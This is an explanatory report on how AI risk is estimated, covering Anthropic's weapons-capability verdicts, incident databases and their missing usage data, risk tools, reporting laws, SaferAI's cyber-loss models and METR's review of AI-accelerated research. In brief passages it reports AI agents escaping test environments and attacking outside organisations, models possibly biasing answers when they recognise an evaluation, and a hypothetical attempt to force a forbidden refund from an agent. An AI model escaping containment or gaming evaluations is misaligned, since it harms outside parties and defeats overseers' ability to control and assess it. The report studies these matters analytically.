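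In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states the CB-1 verdict with varying degrees of certainty. In the summary, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the main text, it finds this "difficult to say with full confidence" and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold. Someone who reads only the summary could mistake a precaution for a finding. In this case, leaving out the uncertainty makes the model look more dangerous.

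Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, though the company acknowledges some uncertainty. Much of the evidence came from very few people. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. None gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert. But with only three raters, up to 63% of such experts might give that score.

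In another exercise, five teams, each combining biologists with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant diseases, while the biologists on the other three were all general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. This might mean that the model gives generalists much of a specialist's ability, but five teams are too few to test this, because chance alone would put both specialist teams in the top two places one time in ten.

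Anthropic had already become less certain about CB-2 in June, when it called its conclusion that Mythos 5 lacked CB-2 capabilities "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It considered the uplift from the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 limited, again with some uncertainty. In July, Anthropic decided to "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. OpenAI used similar language about hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a new model.

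Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on using thresholds to rule capabilities in or out and more on the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic system card. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards in place. That rating depends heavily on how often people get past the filters. None of these uplift trials measured that rate, because most of them deliberately used models without safeguards.

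## Incident databases: counting harms without knowing how much use there was

Incident databases record harms that have already happened, so unlike uplift trials, which try to predict harms, they don't depend on a test resembling real life. Their main gap is data on exposure, or how much a system was used. A database can list every news story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, but it rarely includes how many conversations the chatbot had. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a long list of incidents means the chatbot often gives dangerous advice or only that many people use it.

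*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI also runs the most widely used chatbot, so it would probably rank near the top even if its products were safer than other companies'.

### Where the entries come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and that 123 named people had sent in 84% of them. Human editors decide what to include, but most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the coverage depends a good deal on the reading habits of about a hundred people.

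The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has automated the work in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident or a "hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident. In spring 2026, 37% of the monitor's entries were hazards, and the bar for a hazard is low. On 5 December 2026 the monitor listed a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6 about the dangers of AI. A day earlier it added two entries about what appears to be the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Mengesha and colleagues explain that some duplicates arise because the software groups articles only within a four-day window, so a later follow-up can become a new incident.

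A third collection, AIAAIC, also includes controversies and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by type and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. The tracker gathers no incidents of its own. Nearly all of this material comes from the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the first three collections and describes them all as incidents reported in the news media.

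| Collection | Source of entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles | About 1,800 incidents (November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
| AIAAIC | News reports | 2,034 incidents in one research copy covering May 2023 to June 2026 |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | No separate incidents |

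Incident counts are rising quickly. The OECD's total grew by 35% between spring and December 2026. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, according to Globaia. The security firm RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

Part of the growth reflects what the editors chose to look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Its editor, Atherton (2026), warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating clusters among them as frequencies. He had noticed reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 on political influence. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that a country of fewer than two million people accounts for over half of the world's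 AI-assisted political manipulation. Atherton's search made the record more complete, but it also made Kosovo look worse than countries where nobody had searched.

### Dividing by use

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If recorded incidents double while use triples, the rate of harm per use may have fallen or risen, depending on how the share of incidents recorded has changed. If that share has stayed the same, the rate has fallen by a third. If the share has doubled, because reporters have become more interested, the rate has fallen by two-thirds. If the share has halved, the rate has risen by a third.

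Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for one harm. They considered conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often a chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
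| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

The raw count suggests that the problem grew almost tenfold. By the estimate, the number of bad responses grew by two-thirds, while the rate per conversation fell considerably. A company choosing a chatbot needs the rate, but a health service planning for casualties needs the total number of bad responses.

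The estimate is fragile because nobody counted these conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that figure to all chatbots and both years. The estimated fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's own tests, which imply that the share of bad responses in difficult conversations dropped from roughly 60% to 8% during 2025. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller. After allowing for rough uncertainties, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while the rate fell at only 59%. They gave a 10% probability that the rate rose, and the remaining 32% could not be classified.

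The OECD divides incident counts by measures of news coverage, which is easier to count than use. According to its website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while the OECD talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) described their rate per AI-related event as stable. If a stock market boom doubled the number of stories about AI companies, incidents' share of AI news would fall by up to half even if no product became safer.

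Insurers need a better estimate of how much AI is used, because they have to set a price for each customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of AI use into an index and compares it with an index of incidents. It checks the result by leaving out one or two measures at a time. This can show whether one odd measure is responsible for the trend, but it can't reveal incidents that all the measures miss.

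### Which harms get recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The report must then reach the database and fit the database's definition of an incident.

Losses at these six steps compound. Suppose a visible kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each step and a subtle kind has a 30% chance. About 53% of the visible harms would reach the database (0.9⁶), but only 0.07% of the subtle ones (0.3⁶). If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain 729 visible harms for every subtle one.

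If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, an incident database will probably include it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the problem. An evaluator who relied on the database would rate the chatbot as the greater risk, regardless of how many people each system harmed.

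*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found the same bias. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that a journalist can report. All the accounts came from third parties such as journalists, litigants and regulators, and none from a child. Other incidents stay inside companies until somebody searches the logs, as Anthropic did before its October 2026 report.

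A constant bias would distort trends less. If a database always catches 5% of incidents, then recorded incidents double when actual incidents double, and Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this argument. But press interest changes. In aviation, which has far better records, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). A database built from newspapers could have shown flying becoming more dangerous during that period. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported AI incidents. Deepfakes may make up that large a share of actual incidents, or reporters may recognise them more easily than a biased credit score.

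### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching a batch, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish were in the first. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of incidents.

Suppose one database contains 100 incidents, another contains 80, and 20 appear in both. The first database has 20 of the second one's 80 incidents, or a quarter. If it also has a quarter of all incidents, the total is

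N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400

Together the databases contain 160 different incidents (100 + 80 − 20), so 240 of the estimated 400 are missing from both. Because the databases share so few incidents, sampling error alone gives the total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 260 to 510.

The calculation assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the same news reports violate this assumption. Suppose there really are 400 incidents, of which 100 make headlines and 300 get only a brief local mention. The first database finds 70 of the headline incidents and 30 of the others, and the second finds 56 and 24. The databases still contain 100 and 80 incidents, but they now share about 42, nearly all headline incidents. The formula gives about 190 incidents, less than half the true number.

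Incidents that never reach the press cause a larger error, because neither database can contain them. If the press covered 400 incidents and missed another 1,600, the two databases could still hold 100 and 80 incidents, with 20 in both. The estimate of 400 would then match the number of incidents the press covered but be only a fifth of the true total.

The estimate can also be too high. If the person comparing the lists misses half of the shared incidents, perhaps because the two databases use different titles and dates, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate doubles to 800. The overlap also shrinks, and the estimate rises, if one database concentrates on English-language news and the other on Chinese-language news.

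Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so with careful matching, an estimate from these two would most likely be a minimum. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be useless because every incident in the tracker comes from the database. The formula would return the database's own size, as if no incidents were missing. A better second list would come from a source unconnected to the news, such as insurance claims or a random survey of users.

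### Risk tools built on incident records

Two tools from November 2026 use this kind of record to assess new products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares a product's description with 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and displays the five most relevant, each with ratings of how likely, harmful and urgent a similar failure would be.

Tang and colleagues describe no input that measures how much people used the systems that failed. A widely used type of product will tend to have more recorded failures to match, and a new type will have few. This matters because the products are changing quickly. The share that Tang and colleagues classified as autonomous agents rose from 1% in their first collection to 18% in the second.

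The evaluation of RiskLens did not test whether its likelihood ratings are accurate. A language model chose its incidents over those from a simple text search in 86% of comparisons, which shows that the incidents are relevant. In a study without a control group, 21 participants became more confident in their risk assessments after using the tool. Tang and colleagues present the ratings as initial assessments that users can adjust, but a user without exposure data has little basis for adjusting them.

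*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether published evidence supports the claim that a given risk applies to a given use of AI. The software breaks the claim into parts, searches the web for each and calculates the share of parts that the results support. If the share is above half, the verdict is "supporting". Otherwise it is "contradicting", even if the search found no evidence either way.

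LITMUS wrongly rejected a risk that had caused a real failure at the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its software mispriced houses. The case was reduced to a general description of a model that predicts house prices, and LITMUS rejected the risk because the search found research on highly accurate price models. Researchers publish models that work well more readily than models that don't, so a literature search has the same bias.

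LITMUS recognised the recorded risk in 196 of 200 uses based on the AI Incident Database. But all 200 risks were already documented, so the test can't show how the tool handles harms that nobody has written about. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that it does worse on these. The literature on risks from interacting AI agents is thin, for example, so the tool more often finds no support for them, even when they apply. They recommend reading such results as gaps in the evidence, but a user who sees only the word "contradicting" is unlikely to do so.

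*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for approving AI systems, classifies each claim about a system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. If nobody has monitored a possible harm, the absence of reports leaves the claim unresolved, and an organisation may not fully deploy the system while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. The procedure also requires every rate to have a stated unit of exposure, so "12 incidents" would not qualify.

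Srivastava gives an invented example in which the claim is that attempts to force a forbidden refund from a customer service agent succeed no more than 10% of the time, a limit set in advance. If 25 attempts all fail, the claim remains unresolved because the true success rate could still be above 10%. If 60 attempts all fail, that is enough to support the claim.

This rule prevents a blank from becoming a "low" rating, but it would also hold back many harmless new products, because new products have the shortest records. Srivastava softens the rule by allowing restricted use if a tested safeguard outside the model blocks the harm. The rule seems right for severe harms, where a mistaken approval does far more harm than a delay. For minor harms, a clear label saying that evidence is missing would probably be enough. Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves decisions.

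### What companies have to report

Laws can require companies to disclose incidents that journalists would never find. The main AI-specific disclosure requirements are in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
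| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 15 days, or 10 after a death | August 2026 in the original act |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

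The two state laws are the narrowest. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they would not apply to a pharmacy chatbot that gave one customer a wrong dose. The AI Act covers more, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that its definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

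The public will see little of what companies report. Mengesha and colleagues note that the state laws don't require public disclosure, and that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The reports mainly serve to start investigations. According to an entry in the OECD monitor from 4 December 2026, the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations.

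None of these reporting duties requires a company to state how much people used the system. Regulators could receive twice as many reports in 2027 as in 2026 and still not know whether the systems had become more dangerous. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which could produce usage figures, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. US crash reporting rules for automated vehicles also don't require companies to report usage.

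Insurers may obtain the missing figures before regulators do. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool incident data from public sources and policyholders, and work with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. Developers could also publish more figures like OpenAI's 0.15%, without which Mengesha and colleagues would have had little basis for estimating the number of conversations about suicide.

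## A cyber-risk model: expert estimates in place of data

Incident databases contain too few AI-assisted cyberattacks, described in too little detail, to show how much damage AI adds. Modellers can instead divide an attack into parts and ask specialists to estimate each part. The research organisation SaferAI did this in 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

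annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the annual loss is $100 million. The modellers estimate the loss once for a world without AI and again for attackers who use AI of a given ability. They measure uplift as the ratio between the two estimates.

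### Choosing scenarios and setting a baseline

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. Their example lists of each allow 560 combinations. They kept nine, ranging from amateurs defrauding small firms by email to state hackers spying on weapons makers.

The baseline figures come from police and government reports, security companies, the press and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These sources are incomplete because attackers mostly publicise their successes, and victims may hide an attack or never notice it. If failed attempts go unrecorded, the estimated number of attempts is too low and the estimated success rate is too high. These errors partly cancel because the model multiplies the two numbers.

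Even the total damage from cybercrime is uncertain. Estimates differed by several orders of magnitude before *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, 2026) narrowed the range. An error in this baseline makes the estimate of damage from AI wrong by the same factor. If AI raises losses by 1%, it adds $1 billion a year to a baseline of $100 billion but $10 billion to a baseline of $1 trillion. For a type of attack that has never happened, the baseline is zero, so the estimated damage from AI is also zero, however much AI raises the risk.

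A specialist reviewed each baseline. To check that reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Linking test scores to risk

No data show how an AI system's test score affects the number or success of real attacks, so SaferAI asked experts for estimates. It used two benchmarks, Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws). For each quantity in a risk model, the experts estimated what the value would be if a given task were the hardest one the AI could solve.

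Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their numbers. This is a version of the Delphi method, which collects private estimates first so that a confident speaker can't sway the others from the start.

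The modellers then had to decide which level of ability a real AI system had reached, even though AI systems don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best system had solved five of the 47 tasks. In a ranking from easiest to hardest, produced mostly by a language model, those five came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. They then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks that they had treated as too hard for it.

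### From guesses to a distribution

Software turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters control where it peaks and how wide it is. If an expert's best guess is 20% and the plausible range is 10% to 40%, the software fits a Beta curve to those numbers.

For numbers of attacks and amounts of money, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, the average is

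(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks a group most likely makes 10 attempts a year but could make anywhere from 5 to 45. The average is then 15. Multiplying best guesses would therefore understate the average loss whenever the plausible values extend further above the best guess than below it.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values to get an annual loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the loss is, if the distributions are right.

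### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the four quantities in the $100 million example is known within a factor of 3, so its 95% interval runs from a third of the best estimate to three times it. The annual loss is the product of the four quantities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The spread of the sum then grows with the square root of the number of quantities. Since √4 × ln 3 = ln 9, the annual loss is known within a factor of 9.

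If the errors all move together, they don't cancel, so the spread is 4 × ln 3 = ln 81 and the loss is known only within a factor of 81. When every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the factor is 3^√(4 + 12r).

| Correlation between errors | Loss known within a factor of | 95% interval | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | $11 million to $900 million | $190 million |
| 0.25 | 18 | $5.5 million to $1.8 billion | $300 million |
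| 0.5 | 32 | $3.1 million to $3.2 billion | $480 million |
| 1 | 81 | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion | $1.2 billion |

The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best estimates are the same in every row, but the average loss rises more than sixfold from the top row to the bottom because very large losses become more likely. If a regulator required 95% confidence that the loss stays below $1 billion, the top row would easily meet that requirement but the bottom row would not.

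The errors are probably correlated. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is usually good at other parts too. The quantities also affect one another, since more criminals will attempt an attack that often succeeds. An expert who overrates AI will also tend to overrate it in all their estimates.

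Modellers assume independence mainly because the alternative requires more estimates. Five quantities have 10 pairwise correlations, and ten quantities have 45. A copula, a mathematical function that links separate distributions without changing any of them, can represent these correlations, but someone still has to estimate them. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of SaferAI's work, the modellers explain that they left copulas out because they would add to the experts' burden for an uncertain benefit. That is understandable, but leaving the correlations out amounts to guessing that they are all zero. An easier compromise would be to try a few values of a single shared correlation, as in the table, and report how much the result changes.

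SaferAI's simulation captures some of the dependence, because each draw takes all its values from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four quantities and another thinks it changes none. Drawing from one expert at a time gives an uplift of either 16 or 1, for an average of 8.5. Averaging the experts' views on each quantity first would give 1.5⁴, or about 5. But the simulation treats the errors in each expert's estimates as independent.

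### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for email fraud by amateurs. Estimated losses were even higher for a hypothetical AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues report the increases with ranges that cover only the middle half of each distribution, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

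Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because SaferAI included only scenarios in which it expected AI to help. The email fraud estimates also rest on a poor proxy. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive people, so the estimates depend on guessing its persuasive skill from its hacking skill.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models that supplied the estimates, whose answers included the possibility that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers. But the models also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. For the group that most likely makes 10 attempts a year, within a range of 5 to 45, the average is 15. If a language model estimates that AI raises the most likely number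 to 11, within a range of 8 to 14, the average falls to 11, which lowers the estimated risk even though the most likely number rose. If the averages of all four quantities fell by the same proportion, the estimated loss would fall by 71%.

The models also make the simplifying assumptions that attackers can use AI that has no safeguards and that defenders don't respond, both of which overstate the loss. But the models don't cover entirely new kinds of attack, and they probably understate rare, enormous losses, because the experts estimated averages and few people can judge extreme events intuitively.

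*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also uses estimates from specialists and forecasters, in this case about malicious programs that spread by themselves. In a scenario where AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop top-level tools, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold. These figures assume that AI gives attackers that ability, so a risk rating would also require an estimate of how likely that is.

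### How far people and language models disagreed

SaferAI's nine human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those numbers grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They disagreed partly about how crime works, with some expecting AI to bring in new ransomware attackers and others thinking that newcomers would still lack the reputation they need among criminals and victims.

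An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average has reason to be less certain and give wider ranges. To check whether the experts did this, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when they were far from the average. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One estimate of a quantity with AI was only a third of the baseline, and one expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

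Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which people had also estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and always within 15%. But its estimates of the other three quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, the estimated loss would be 37 times lower. In practice, the two sets of estimates for the increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

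Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. In earlier tests that Murray and colleagues describe, the language model's estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts but not another. The model also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, and its uncertainty didn't steadily grow for systems that don't exist yet. The human experts' answers mostly lacked these faults. The five invented experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model.

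*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) argues that language models may have absorbed enough technical knowledge to give useful probabilities, cheaply enough for modellers to use them widely. Jackson and colleagues consider the approach promising but warn that it is circular, since it uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. A model that recognises an evaluation might also bias its answers. The best test would be to have language models estimate risks whose true rates are known but were not in their training data.

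### Bayesian networks

A model can account for some dependence between variables by representing what causes it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written messages, and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If better AI makes attacks both more common and more successful, arrows run from one "AI ability" node to the nodes for attack frequency and attack success.

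SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones built mainly to calculate a total loss. Jackson and colleagues want larger networks that include defences, such as email filters and staff training, and that can work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. A network can also absorb new evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system can help attackers at an expert level. A test gives a positive result for 90% of systems that can and 30% of systems that can't. After a positive result, the probability is

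(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If the chance of unacceptable damage is 50% with such a system and 10% without it, the network's overall estimate rises from 18% to 27%. The network updates every other variable connected to AI ability in the same way.

The formula for pooling a small group's results with the average can also combine expert opinion with field data. If an expert's estimate of a 10% success rate counts as much as 20 observed cases, and investigators then record 12 successful attacks in 60 cases, the combined estimate is 17.5%.

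This kind of model requires a lot of data. If a variable depends on three others with four possible states each, its table needs 64 rows, and if it depends on five, the table needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues would fill the tables from AI tests, red-teaming, threat reports, studies of how people respond to fraud, and expert elicitation. They warn that security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. Their own network, for email fraud, is only an illustration and gives no overall risk estimate.

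The available figures also rarely isolate the effect of AI. An industry group counted about 275,000 fraudulent email and website attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the fourfold increase AI caused. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for converting a test result into a probability of real harm. That conversion is the weakest step in SaferAI's models, and Bayesian networks depend on it too. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics when defences improve.

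### Whether numbers built on guesses help

Supporters of these models argue that people make the same guesses anyway, without writing them down. An executive who rates a risk "low" has assumed something about how many criminals would use the system. Once that assumption is a number, a specialist can say that it is wrong and by how much. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* points to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics attacked its numbers and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979, but reviewers could examine its assumptions one by one, and quantitative analysis gradually improved. Numerical predictions can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and losses stay flat, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" losses is too vague to be proved wrong.

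Supporters also expect the models to show which missing data matter most. SaferAI's first results were disappointing here, because all four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty. In the factor-of-3 example, where the four quantities also contribute equally, measuring one of them perfectly would reduce the overall uncertainty only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.7, assuming independent errors. A company would need better data on several quantities to reduce the uncertainty much further.

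The main objection is that nobody can validate the models. Forecasters can check predictions of flood damage against past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate haven't happened. The comparison with nuclear power is also imperfect, because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail far more completely than anyone can list the uses of a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs change, which would expose a fragile model but wouldn't show that a stable one is correct.

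They also suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual losses but rank safeguards in the same order by how much damage they prevent, and a company choosing between safeguards needs only the ranking. Matching results are weaker evidence if the models share their sources, as is agreement among specialists who have all read the same studies.

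The critics are right about claims that losses stay below a threshold, which matter most for a risk rating. Large errors can leave a ranking of safeguards unchanged if they affect every option alike, but they undermine a claim that the annual loss stays below $1 billion. A developer making such a claim should at least report the result under strongly correlated errors, because the evidence doesn't support the rating if it changes under that assumption.

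### Insurance without a loss history

Insurers face the same problem, because they normally set prices from past claims and have few from AI. They have dealt with a new digital risk before, in cyberattacks. Carrier Management (2016) reported that AIR Worldwide, a company that builds risk models for insurers, was preparing a set of fixed cyberattack scenarios with a cost for each. It was also developing a model that would estimate the average annual loss and the chance of losses exceeding any given amount, as models of natural disasters do. Ten years later, the Geneva Association (2026) was still recommending that the industry improve how it shares cyber data.

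An insurer without a loss history can charge more, cap what it pays or exclude the risk. Suppose it expects AI failures to cost $2,000 per customer a year, within a factor of 3. Charging $6,000 would cover the top of that range, but careful customers might then not buy, leaving the insurer with the riskier ones. A cap of $1 million per customer would limit each claim even if the estimate is badly wrong.

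Neither measure protects the insurer if many customers have losses at the same time. If 10,000 customers pay $6,000 each, the insurer collects $60 million. If they all use the same AI model and one fault causes 5% of them to claim $1 million each, it owes $500 million. To limit that loss, the insurer needs a cap on total payments for one event, or an exclusion for faults that many customers share, though an exclusion leaves the customers with the loss.

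## Withheld evidence: ratings that outsiders cannot check

Insurers lack a loss history for AI because few of the losses have happened yet. In other cases the evidence exists, but a company withholds it from the people who rely on the risk rating, as Tesla did for months with its crash descriptions. Similarly, a few companies hold most of the data on how far AI is speeding up AI research. The stakes there are much higher, because dangerous abilities could arrive faster than safeguards if models help to build their successors.

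In 2026 Anthropic gave access to some of its data to METR, the non-profit that had run short of hard tasks for its time-horizon measurements. METR published its conclusions on 5 November without most of the evidence behind them.

### What METR examined and found

METR's review of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

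*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. Most of the team concluded that on well-specified tasks, the models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

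The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it is.

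On the second question, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of improvement has doubled, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and without it the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true rate is 1.3 times the old one, AI contributes only 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is three times the old one, AI contributes 1.6 times. So even if the 80% is right, AI's contribution is uncertain by a factor of almost seven. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

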